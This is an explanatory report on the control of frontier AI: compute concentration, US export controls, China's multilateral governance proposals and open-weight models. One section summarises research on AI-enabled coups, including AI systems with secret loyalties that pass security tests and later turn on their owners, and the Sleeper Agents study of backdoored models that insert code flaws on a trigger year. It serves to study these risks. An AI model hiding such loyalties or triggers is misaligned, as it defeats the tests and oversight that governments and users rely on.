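# Who should control advanced AI: China's proposals for shared governance, national control, and the power of a few companies

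## What controlling advanced AI means, and who could do it

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, called frontier models, and the systems that developers build on them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make these models. Governments disagree about whether final authority over them should belong to the companies, the states where the companies operate, groups of allied states, or bodies that any state can join. Two events in the summer of 2026 illustrated this disagreement. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two new American models, and for more than two weeks almost nobody could use them. In July, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI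 Cooperation Organization* (2026).

In this dispute, control means the power to permit or forbid a step in a model's development or use, and to enforce that decision. Hosting an AI safety summit gives a government influence, perhaps a lot of it, but not control.

### Models, compute and open weights

A general-purpose model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then handle many kinds of task, from summarizing a document to writing computer code. What it learns is stored in its weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training. They first run a huge dataset through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the data better. In post-training, they adjust the weights again with selected examples and graded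 attempts, so that the model follows instructions, works through problems and refuses certain requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

Much of that money buys compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as any broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 10^26 operations would take about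 29,000 chips 100 days.

The threshold is only a rough measure of capability. Recent improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from using more computation when a model runs, so a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. California's legislature seems to have expected this, since it told a state agency to review the definition every year.

Developers of closed models keep the weights, or trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which helps researchers and companies with little money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is watching. A company can shut down a closed model, and a government can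 order it to do so, but neither can shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

### Six points of control

The earliest point of control is the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is unusually easy to govern, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats their reasons: outsiders can detect it, sellers can exclude a buyer, it can be counted, and a few firms control the design, the fabrication and the critical equipment. Algorithms are harder to control because people can send them by email. The US government mainly decides who can buy chips, through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell or provide goods abroad. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

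Since 19 November 2026 the US controls have also covered rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China or certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of compute, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. TechCrunch estimates that this amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training rate given earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach California's 10^26 threshold, so the rule applies to data centres far smaller than those that train frontier models. A foreign data centre that starts selling such access needs US authorization even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets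 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

At least in the United States, companies decide for themselves whether to train a model. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a voluntary testing scheme and states that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also requires any frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Neither measure lets an official stop a training run. The US government can use export controls to deny chips to a foreign developer, which is an indirect veto, but those controls don't give it the same power over a company training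 in the United States.

Control over release is less clear. By law the American developer decides. Under the executive order, it may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized the details in August 2026 without publishing them. In late September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) found that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors. Under deadlines set in later meetings, the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by the end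 of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Voluntary schemes can still constrain companies in practice. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners officials had approved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". China gives the state a more formal role through its 2023 measures on generative AI, which require a security assessment before a provider opens certain services to the public.

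A government can also control advanced AI by restricting foreign users' access to it, as the US did on 12 June 2026. Until then, US export controls had mostly concerned chips and other hardware, as The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* observed. That evening the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. Officials were apparently worried about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company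 promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called the order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and noted doubts about whether export law permits it. Foreign governments had no formal say in imposing or lifting the order, although their citizens and firms lost access to the models.

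How people use a model depends first on the developer's terms, and a developer can refuse even its own government. Anthropic reportedly would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A state can therefore penalize a developer for refusing, and it can also prosecute people for particular uses, such as breaking into computers. With open-weight models, only prosecution is left, and it comes after the harm is done.

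Nobody decides how to distribute the gains. Companies set prices, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on earlier work on market concentration, says those at the top of the supply chain have the most freedom to do so. Home governments tax the profits. Other countries get what they can buy and what donors offer. Donors mostly offer capacity building, meaning training, equipment and technical help that let poorer countries use or build AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year for countries with most of the world's population, and the training doesn't entitle them to any revenue, chips or models.

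### Four possible holders

Companies control advanced AI wherever no government has stepped in. Each developer's management makes the decisions, either alone or under a joint pledge such as the White House accord.

National control means that a state makes the decisions because the developer, the chip factory or the data centre is on its territory. These can be in three different states. An American company may run its model in a Malaysian data centre on chips made in Taiwan, in which case the American government could withhold the model, the Malaysian government the data centre, and the Taiwanese government the chips.

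A coalition of selected states includes only a few governments, as in the G7 or Pax Silica, the US-led group formed in late 2025 to secure AI and chip supply chains. A small coalition can still be strong if its members have what everyone else needs, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have shown by restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

Multilateral control means that decisions about advanced AI follow rules many states have agreed on, usually through an intergovernmental organization that all of them can join.

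The same technical tools could serve any of these holders. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can keep records of their customers, verify what they are doing and cut off their access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that a provider able to enforce one state's export controls could, under different rules, monitor a shared international pool of compute. Technology therefore limits what any holder can do, but it does not determine who should hold control.

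### What an international body can do

An organization that all states may join can still have very little to do. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, broke the possible work of an international AI body into separate functions. Merge a few of theirs, count discussion and punishment separately, and there are seven:

- A forum brings governments together to talk and to issue declarations. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance is one.
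- Scientific advice gives them a common account of the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing in AI.
- Standards are shared technical rules, for example on how to test a model. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, run a joint subcommittee on AI, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects to continue this work. Developers need not follow such standards unless a law or contract makes them.
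- Technical aid is capacity building through a common institution, and may include access to models or compute.
- Inspection checks whether members keep their promises. The model that people usually have in mind is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, an accounting and inspection system for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.
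- Enforcement imposes a cost on those who break the rules, for instance by cutting off their supply of chips.
- Joint development means that states build something together and own it together, as European governments did with the physics laboratory CERN. The EU's EuroHPC programme already pools public supercomputers and offers them to European users for training AI.

A body can control other people's models through enforcement and its own models through joint development. Inspection comes close to control because the prospect of discovery may deter a violator, but an inspector still needs someone who will act on the findings. The first four functions can shape what governments want and can do, but they cannot stop anyone.

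The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, includes nearly every state but has little control over AI. When Ho and colleagues matched existing international efforts on AI to functions in 2023, they listed the union only under building consensus, for its AI for Good initiative. Their only entry under controlling the inputs to AI was the semiconductor export controls of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which allowed three governments to keep chips from a developer.

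### The main positions

China wants states to decide together, with a larger voice for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also defends digital sovereignty, a state's claimed right to choose its own technology and set the rules for it at home. At WAICO's launch, Xi called for "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned against stretching national security too far, The Indian Express reported. The United States rejects global governance of AI and relies on national rules, export controls and allied coalitions. At home, Trump has promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according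 to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and he wants every nation to have a say. Others would start with inspection and build an agency like the IAEA. The companies are split. OpenAI has asked for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and the head of Anthropic has called on leading firms to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, instead stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products, AP reported in September 2026.

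## The concern that a few companies or countries will dominate

Most proposals for shared control of advanced AI respond to a worry about domination. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call the technology too important for a handful of companies or a few powerful states to decide its future. Both sat on the UN advisory body that made this case in 2023, and Chinese officials give a similar warning about monopoly. The worry is an argument with four premises:

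1. Very few organizations, in very few countries, can build frontier models.
2. The causes of this will last.
3. Control over frontier models brings economic and political power.
4. The people who hold that power answer to few others.

If all four are true, a few companies and governments will make decisions that affect billions of people who have no say in them. If the concentration is temporary, competition may fix the problem before a new institution could start work. If the people in charge already answer to courts, voters and competitors, the case for another layer of control is weaker.

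### How few make frontier AI

The clearest evidence of concentration is the ownership of chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that build the largest data centres. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

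Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these are estimates. Epoch AI takes the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have produced and divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, which are only a rough guide to real performance. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Including smuggled chips probably wouldn't change it much, since Epoch AI cites an estimate of somewhat over 100,000 smuggled in 2024, and 5 per cent of the world total is about a million H100-equivalents. Rented capacity could matter more, which is presumably why the US brought it under its export controls in November.

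The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what each leading American developer was using in December 2025, mostly from disclosed power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
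|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the world's capacity. The capacity figure, 17.1 million, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI. So most AI chips are used for something other than frontier development, which in principle leaves room for more developers. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) warns that the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years.

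Counting models gives a less lopsided picture. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from a few other places. Companies produced 87 of the year's 95, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or many citations, so the list isn't complete and doesn't rank the models. Anthropic had only seven models on it, yet in March 2026 it had the best-performing model. Its lead over the best Chinese model was 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

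Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the AI chips but produce nearly a third of the notable models, some of them close to the best, so a country's share of chips is evidently a poor measure of what its developers can do. Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip ownership or model development. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that American developers depend on.

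### Why the leaders tend to stay ahead

Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use the model. If a model costs $500 million to train, that is 50 cents per user for a company with a billion users, roughly OpenAI's number, and $50 per user for a company with ten million. Serving each user also costs money, but the smaller company has to recover a hundred times as much training cost per user before it makes a profit. The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A follower that learns from published results can avoid some failed experiments, which helps explain how Chinese developers stay close to the leaders with fewer chips.

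Anyone taking on these costs needs capital and a supplier of chips. MacroMicro, an economic data company, puts the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), this spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and demand for AI output still seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A newcomer must therefore compete for scarce computing power with customers who can sign contracts worth billions. Public funding is much smaller. Stanford HAI found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 14 times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

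Revenue and new investment then pay for the next model. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because the chips also improved, its computing capacity grew about seventeenfold. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Chinese developers have much less to reinvest. Six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

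AI that speeds up AI research is a newer way that a few companies or countries could come to dominate. A developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside the company has access to it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, had recently been doubling about every month when valued at the prices customers pay. Research may be speeding up far less than this use is growing.

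Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a rival and its unreleased model doubles the pace of its research. By the time the rival has a comparable model four months later, the leader has done work that would have taken eight months at the old pace, and the rival has done four months' worth. The leader's advantage in ability has doubled, from four months' worth of work to eight. The rival is still only four months behind, because it now works at double speed too.

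The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* (2026), while China's share has fallen. The ranking of AI developers is much less stable than this concentration of compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic now set the course of AI and are too close to rank, but it leaves out Google, which has almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Money and chips seem to get a company into the leading group without determining which company leads it.

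Skilled people may also spread out. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with about half of that drop in the last year. This might eventually help other countries, but it won't give them data centres.

### Falling prices and open weights

A country that cannot build a frontier model may still be able to get a good one cheaply. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) in about two years. Developers who compete on price pass much of the savings from better hardware and software on to their customers, but those customers still depend on their supplier.

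Open-weight models reduce that dependence, since nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), by August it was third on the Vals Index, a ranking of models by test results, behind two Anthropic models. It also cost much less to run than the leading American models. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

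How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends on the test. In May, before Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI (2026) put the average lag at four months on its combined index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

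These lags are also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, when the best closed model already scored 60. That difference may hardly matter to a hospital that wants to summarize records, but it matters a great deal to someone defending a power grid against attackers who have the better model.

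Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common level, Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many universities and ministries would have to rent that capacity, quite possibly from a large American cloud company. Open weights therefore reduce the power of model developers more than the power of the companies that own the chips.

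### Beijing's proposed limits on downloads

The supply of open weights is also concentrated. Chinese labs provide nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models*. Transpacifica published it in response to a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

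On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the closest had used about a fifth of that compute. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. Chinese labs are short of chips and often build very large models that activate only a small part of their network for any task, so the size threshold covers models that the training threshold misses. More models will pass the size threshold soon. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China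 plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The draft may be mild. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that it exempts technology that is already public, and that open-source releases may qualify for "automatic authorization". Foreigners could still use a covered model through the developer's online service, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and promised that companies could go ahead with open-source exports after registering them. If it keeps that promise, open releases could continue much as before, but officials would have a record of each one and the legal power to block future releases.

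Comments closed on 15 November. The rules are not yet final, but exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Some companies have already changed their releases. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of government pressure, because the company had also kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

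Refusing licences would affect only new releases, but the models foreign users already have would fall further behind every month. Chinese open-weight models are a real alternative today for anyone who worries about depending on American companies, but the Chinese government could block new releases.

### From market power to political power

A supplier has power over its customers when they cannot easily go elsewhere. Competition among five American developers limits what each can charge, and a customer who dislikes one company's terms can try another. Competition gives less protection against the American government, which has authority over all five and in June cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. Chesterman and Hall write that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI and will import rules and tools designed elsewhere.

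Companies also have growing influence on the people who write those rules. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI has risen from 13 to 37 per cent, while academics' share has fallen to 15 per cent. Much of what legislators learn about frontier AI comes from people with a financial interest in it. Testifying does not let companies dictate laws, and legislators have good reasons to hear from those who build the systems.

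Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the worry to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought. Anyone who seizes a state today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to carry out the orders, officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. The authors argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

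- A head of government or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots, for instance, might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
- A small group inside a company or a government keeps for itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers, and uses it to gather power until it can take over.

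All of this depends on AI that could replace most soldiers and officials, or give its holders an overwhelming advantage, and on institutions careless enough to allow it. No one has shown that such a coup is possible now. But the idea of secret loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

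A coup that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI needs a lasting lead, and competition among labs makes such a lead harder to keep. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that competitors will soon have such abilities and that open models eventually will too. But it also points out that wider access reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a state, since a small group could then attack important digital systems without much expertise. There are early signs of this problem. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

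Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best models with several independent parties. They also say governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The possible plotters they consider include presidents and generals as well as executives, so their paper argues for dividing control and gives little support to transferring it from companies to a single government.

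### Who can overrule the companies

Company executives answer to their boards and investors, and to the courts and government of their home country. Outsiders know less about the companies' work than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their most resource-intensive models are, how much data they were trained on or how long training took, according to Stanford HAI, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

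The main check that companies accept is a safety policy they write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one that lists dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. The company decides whether a model's abilities have reached the policy's thresholds, and it can change the policy. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 makes such promises somewhat harder to ignore, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its published plan. The bad publicity would probably hurt a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute more than the fine would.

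Some companies now also give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which it may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can tell the public that a model is dangerous, which is more than outsiders could do before, but the company still decides whether to release it.

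Chesterman and Hall accept that voluntary commitments have a role, but deny that they can replace public authority. At present, the American government has the most direct power to overrule American developers, and the Chinese government has the most direct power to overrule Chinese ones. The European Union's market is large enough for it to set conditions on products sold there, while a small country can only refuse a product and do without it.

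## China's argument for sharing decisions among states

China's government wants every state, including the many that will never build a frontier model, to have a say in the rules for AI, and it wants states to agree on those rules mainly at the United Nations. It has made this case in five official texts since October 2023 and in a UN resolution it sponsored in 2024. The basic principles have hardly changed in that time, but China has added offers of practical help, a new organization and a more direct complaint about American power.

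### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 position paper

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), which Xi Jinping announced that October, already contained most of the argument. It starts from the principle that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. China objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It called for open-source release of AI technology, a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and decisions by consensus. Companies that provide AI abroad would have to obey the laws of the countries they serve. China also supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, but did not say what powers it should have.

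In 2024 China took a milder version of its initiative to the UN General Assembly, which adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) by consensus on 1 July. The resolution had over 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Its wording may explain why so many governments could accept it. It replaces the initiative's equal rights with "equal opportunities", includes respect for intellectual property, and makes technology transfer subject to terms that both sides agree to. It leaves out military AI, refers repeatedly to human rights, and mostly "encourages" or "calls upon" states to act. It doesn't mention monopolies or coercive measures, although its request for a "non-discriminatory business environment" may allude to them. The sponsors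 therefore endorsed help for poorer countries, but not China's view of export controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, pressed that view separately. He thanked the United States for its role in the resolution and criticized a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

China also set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with Zambia. More than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organizations attended a meeting of the group in spring 2026, according to Global Times' *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation*.

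A year after the resolution, China presented a thirteen-point plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes AI as an "international public good" and the UN as the "main channel" for governing digital technology. Under the plan, leading AI countries should help developing ones by building infrastructure with them, setting up joint laboratories, training people, creating shared datasets, and arranging to recognize each other's safety assessments. The plan makes one large qualification by calling for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology resources, without defining which resources are sensitive.

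Premier Li Qiang opened the conference with the warning about monopoly, saying that without wider agreement AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). He also complained about the shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent, and he proposed the body that became WAICO. Li named no country, according to Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025), but President Trump had announced a plan to keep American AI dominant just days earlier.

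China's State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) is a white paper on the whole international order, with only a few paragraphs on AI. Its main contribution is a political theory behind the earlier demands. It argues that all states are sovereign equals, so all are entitled to take part in global decisions and to benefit from them, and a few developed nations may not dominate. In China's bluntest language about American policy, the white paper accuses some countries of building "small yards with high walls" and stretching the idea of national security to hold back others' economies. The phrase plays on "small yard, high fence", American officials' term for strict controls on a small number of technologies. Mahmud (2026) reported the paper's release on 17 June, five days after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

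Xi's speech a month later focused more on what China would do. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) groups the familiar principles under four headings: openness, security, cultural diversity and solidarity. Xi asked for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date" and for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. Besides the 5,000 training places, he promised to set up AI application centres with six regional organizations, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to bring a Chinese AI weather-warning system into use in 30 countries. On the same day, Chinese ministries issued a plan for cooperation on data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

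The latest text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), is only partly about AI. It went to a UN cybersecurity body that the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) describes as the UN's first permanent forum on how states use information and communications technology. Until then, China had mainly defended a state's right to develop AI. The position paper adds a right to choose AI technologies, products and services without having to take sides, which probably matters more to a country that will always buy its models from someone else. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents this "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows its older one of cyber sovereignty. China also asked for global standards and a global system for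 testing the risks of large models, and insisted that neither private companies nor small groups of states should take over governance.

### The argument step by step

Chinese officials don't set their case out as a proof, but the texts support a fairly clear argument:

1. AI is a public good that should benefit all of humanity.
2. Every state has an equal right to develop AI and to choose its suppliers.
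3. Export controls and closed blocs deny that right to the states outside them.
4. The risks of AI cross borders, and no state or company can manage them alone.
5. Therefore all states should make the rules together, under the UN.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own. If only the first three steps were true, the remedy might simply be for the United States to lift its controls, which would need no new global rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made the fourth claim in September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026).

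Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a fuller version of this argument in the state-run newspaper Guangming Daily. In Liao (2026), *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* (roughly, "Advancing global AI governance together, for the positive and for good"), he argues that a few developed countries sustain a monopoly through their lead in algorithms, computing power and data. They export their technology, which lets them set the standards, and the standards help them keep the profits. In his account, developing countries supply data to the big platforms, get no share of what the data earns, and take on new security risks. Blocs that restrict chips and models make it even harder for these countries to catch up.

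This account explains how the third step would happen, but it depends on who counts as a monopolist. Liao blames developed countries, and China calls itself the largest developing country, so his description excludes China by definition. Yet Chinese developers now dominate the supply of open models. A poor country whose hospitals and ministries rely on Chinese models could also end up following another country's standards and receiving no share of the profits.

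Liao's account of the risks supports the fourth step. He distinguishes flaws inside AI systems, such as invented answers and bias, from dangers that cross borders when terrorists or criminal gangs obtain capable models. He says open-source models are one of the easiest ways for these groups to do so. This concern is in tension with his government's wish to spread open-source AI, and may explain why the Action Plan also called for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

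English readers may have met Liao's article through ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026). Its summary of his views on monopoly and risk matches his Chinese text, but its headline greatly overstates his proposal by claiming that Beijing demands UN controls to smash Western monopolies. According to the site, Liao suggested that countries explore ways to monitor AI misuse and share information about it, drawing partly on the nuclear non-proliferation regimes. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines. He made these suggestions as a scholar, and none of the official texts proposes nuclear-style controls.

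### In what sense AI is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others and nobody can be shut out of it, as with national defence. Frontier AI mostly fails both tests. A chip busy with one customer's request cannot serve another's, and the US order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can shut people out. Published model weights are closer to a public good, because copying them takes nothing from anyone, but a user still needs chips to run them.

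Diplomats use the term more loosely, for anything a country provides for the general benefit. Xi seems to mean it this way when he describes China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI". With this looser meaning, the first premise is a claim about how states ought to treat AI. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) quotes another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, making the same kind of claim in the words of its title.

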